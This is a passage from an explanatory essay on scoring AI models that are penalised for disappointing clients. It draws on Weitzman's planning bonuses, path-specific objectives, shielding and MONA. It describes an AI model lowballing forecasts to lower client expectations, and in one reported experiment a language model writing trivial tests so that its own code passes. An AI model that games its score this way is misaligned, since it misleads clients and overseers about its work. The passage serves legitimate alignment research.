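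Suppose the manager raises the target by one unit. This earns b. If output exceeds the target, one unit that would have been a surprise is now part of the promise, so the manager loses a. If output falls short, the shortfall is one unit larger, so the manager loses c. Let q be the probability of missing the target. The manager stops raising it when

b = a(1 − q) + cq, which gives q = (b − a)/(c − a).

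With rates of 1, 2 and 3, q is one half, so the best target is the median. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 80, the manager chooses 60. Raising c to 5 lowers the chosen target to 50, because missing it now costs more. A manager who knows exactly what the factory will produce always does best by choosing that amount as the target.

The assistant's disappointment-sensitive score is a version of this scheme with the rates in the wrong order. When the result x beats the forecast r, the score x + η(x − r) equals r + (1 + η)(x − r). When the result falls short, the score equals r − (1 + ηλ)(r − x). With η = 1 and λ = 2, the rates are a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3. Each delivered point adds 1 to the score if the assistant promised it and 2 if it didn't, so the assistant promises as little as it can.

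The designer can correct the order by adding 1.5 points for each point the assistant forecasts. This raises b to 2.5, which makes q one half again. The score still counts disappointment, but the assistant now does best by forecasting the median. (In the 40-or-80 job, any figure from 40 to 80 is a median, so all of them score the same.)

The correction depends on how much the client trusts the forecast. If the client's expectation moves by only half a point for each point in the forecast, the assistant loses at most 1 point by raising the forecast and still gains 1.5, so it would overpromise. The designer can avoid this by comparing the result with the stated forecast, as the US government does with flight times, but the score will then be less closely related to how the client feels.

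Weitzman thinks paying only for results may be fine when nobody has to plan around them. Factories have to plan around each other's results, because one factory's output is another's raw material. He recommends setting b to the value of a unit promised in advance, a to the value of an unexpected unit, and c to the cost of a one-unit shortfall from the promise. The same reasoning applies to a client who needs to book movers before a builder finishes.

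The scheme can also lead to better work. If the manager would give up 2.5 to avoid the effort of making up a missing unit, and the penalty is 3, the manager will make the effort. The 2.5 then replaces c in the formula, so q rises to two thirds. The manager chooses a more ambitious target and works harder when output would otherwise fall short.

The scheme works less well if planners base next year's proposed target on this year's output, a problem economists call the *ratchet effect*. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, a surprise unit earns the manager 1 this year. If the planners add it to next year's proposed target without raising the proposed bonus, it costs the manager 2 next year. The manager may therefore hold back output. The Soviet rules reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by setting the numbers for five years at a time. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) began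 to analyse the problem with a two-period model. Grigoriadis states in university lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet effect, but slides are weak evidence about a whole economy.

A developer who uses an AI system's past results to set its next targets could create the same incentive if training rewards the system for planning that far ahead.

### Separating the forecaster from the performer

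Another approach uses one system to make the forecast and another to do the work. A proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for accuracy, and the client's satisfaction does not affect its score. The performer receives the disappointment-sensitive score but has no role in making the forecast.

The drawback is that the performer often knows more than the forecaster. Suppose the performer knows in advance whether the result will be 40 or 80, but the forecaster knows only the odds. The client then misses the early, accurate news that can raise the job's value from 50 to as much as 60, as calculated earlier.

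The performer could share its information with the forecaster, but it would have a reason to hide good news. Weitzman describes a similar problem when planners set targets themselves. The planners have to hire expert assessors and still end up arguing with managers about what is achievable.

Even with a separate forecaster, forecasts can come true because the performer responds to them. In the earlier effort example, forecasts of 40 and 60 would both come true, so paying the forecaster for accuracy gives them no reason to choose 60 over 40. Hiding the forecast from the performer would solve this, but sometimes the performer needs to know what the client is planning for.

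### Path-specific objectives

In the job example, the assistant can raise its score by improving the result or by lowering the client's expectation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training an AI system on an objective that counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through a *delicate* part of the world. Something is delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be, such as a person's political beliefs.

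To apply this to the job example, the designer would treat the client's expectation as delicate:

1. Choose a default action, such as giving an honest forecast.
2. Estimate what the client would expect after that default.
3. Score the assistant's actual result against this estimated expectation.

If the default is an honest forecast of 60, the assistant scores 50 on average whatever it actually says, but it can still raise its score by improving the result. When the default can't be simulated, Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or keeping that part at its starting value.

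In a small simulated test of the path-specific objective, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while an agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way and earns 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path. An assistant trained in the same way wouldn't lower a client's expectations on purpose, but could still adapt its work to a client who already expected little.

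In a second simulation, a system recommended articles to users who became more interested in the topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method removes the incentive to influence people, so it is safe only if unintended influence is harmless. It is doubtful that unintended influence on expectations is harmless, because any forecast changes them. An assistant that had learned a gloomy style for a reason other than this incentive might keep it.

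The designer also has to know how forecasts affect beliefs and how beliefs affect the score. Nobody can observe what the same client would have expected after a different forecast, and even the client's actual beliefs are hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues add that deciding what counts as delicate is a difficult ethical choice.

A more basic objection is that cutting the path also removes helpful influence. Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simple games. In one, an agent that was either weak or strong could bluff to avoid an attack, and it learned not to. In the other, the agent could succeed only by telling a partner which of three numbers to bet on, and with that path cut it learned nothing.

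They got better results with *shielding*, which starts from an honest policy and adopts a higher-scoring one only if a program finds that it doesn't deceive anyone. In both games, this produced an honest agent that did as well as any honest agent could. However, the program checked every possible situation, which would be impractical for conversations with real clients.

Carroll and colleagues object that such objectives judge an AI system against the views a person would have had without it. The system is not rewarded for improving on those views, and it may still have an incentive to influence the person. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant judged by his original wishes encourages him to become a poet, and this changes his wishes.

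### Rewarding each step separately

A later paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), avoids having to model the client's beliefs. It trains an agent by giving each step credit only for its immediate reward and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, not for what actually happens later. If an assistant's lower forecast led clients to give better ratings later, this training wouldn't reinforce the lower forecast on the basis of those ratings.

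One of their experiments closely resembles deflation. A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Under the new method, it kept writing useful tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that it hadn't written.

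The method can't stop an agent from earning undeserved approval in a single step. An overseer who likes confident forecasts will get overconfident ones, and one who likes caution will get low ones. Checking forecasts against the results would help, but the method doesn't allow approval to depend on outcomes. When the researchers let it, agents could again learn to exploit the reward over several steps. The overseer therefore has to judge a forecast from the evidence available at the time.

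Agents trained this way may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems posed limited risks.

### How the changes compare

The table shows which forecast scores best for the 40-or-80 job under each change, with η = 1 and λ = 2. Where every forecast scores the same, the designer still has to give the assistant a reason to be honest, such as a small reward for accuracy.

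| Objective | Best forecast | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | the lowest the client will believe | rewards deflation |
| Results alone | all score the same | ignores disappointment |
| Results minus a small squared error | 60 | ignores disappointment |
| Expectation recorded in advance | all score the same | no reward for correcting false hopes |
| Fixed target | all score the same | somebody must set it, and a low one weakens effort |
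| Kahneman-Tversky Optimization on user ratings | the one that earns the most thumbs-ups | expectations still affect the labels |
| Built-in expectation | all score the same | can reward removing hope if losses count heavily |
| Original score with κ = 0.05 | 45 | still biased, and avoids unpredictable work |
| Squared error alone | 60 | rewards predictable results, even bad ones |
| Weitzman's scheme with rates 1, 2 and 3 | any median, here 40 to 80 | ratchet effect |
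| Separate forecaster scored on accuracy | 60 | forecaster may know less than the performer |
| Path-specific objective | all score the same | no reward for informing the client |
| Shielding | the highest-scoring one that passes the deception check | the check is impractical outside small games |
| Approval of each step | the one the overseer likes best | depends on the overseer's judgment |
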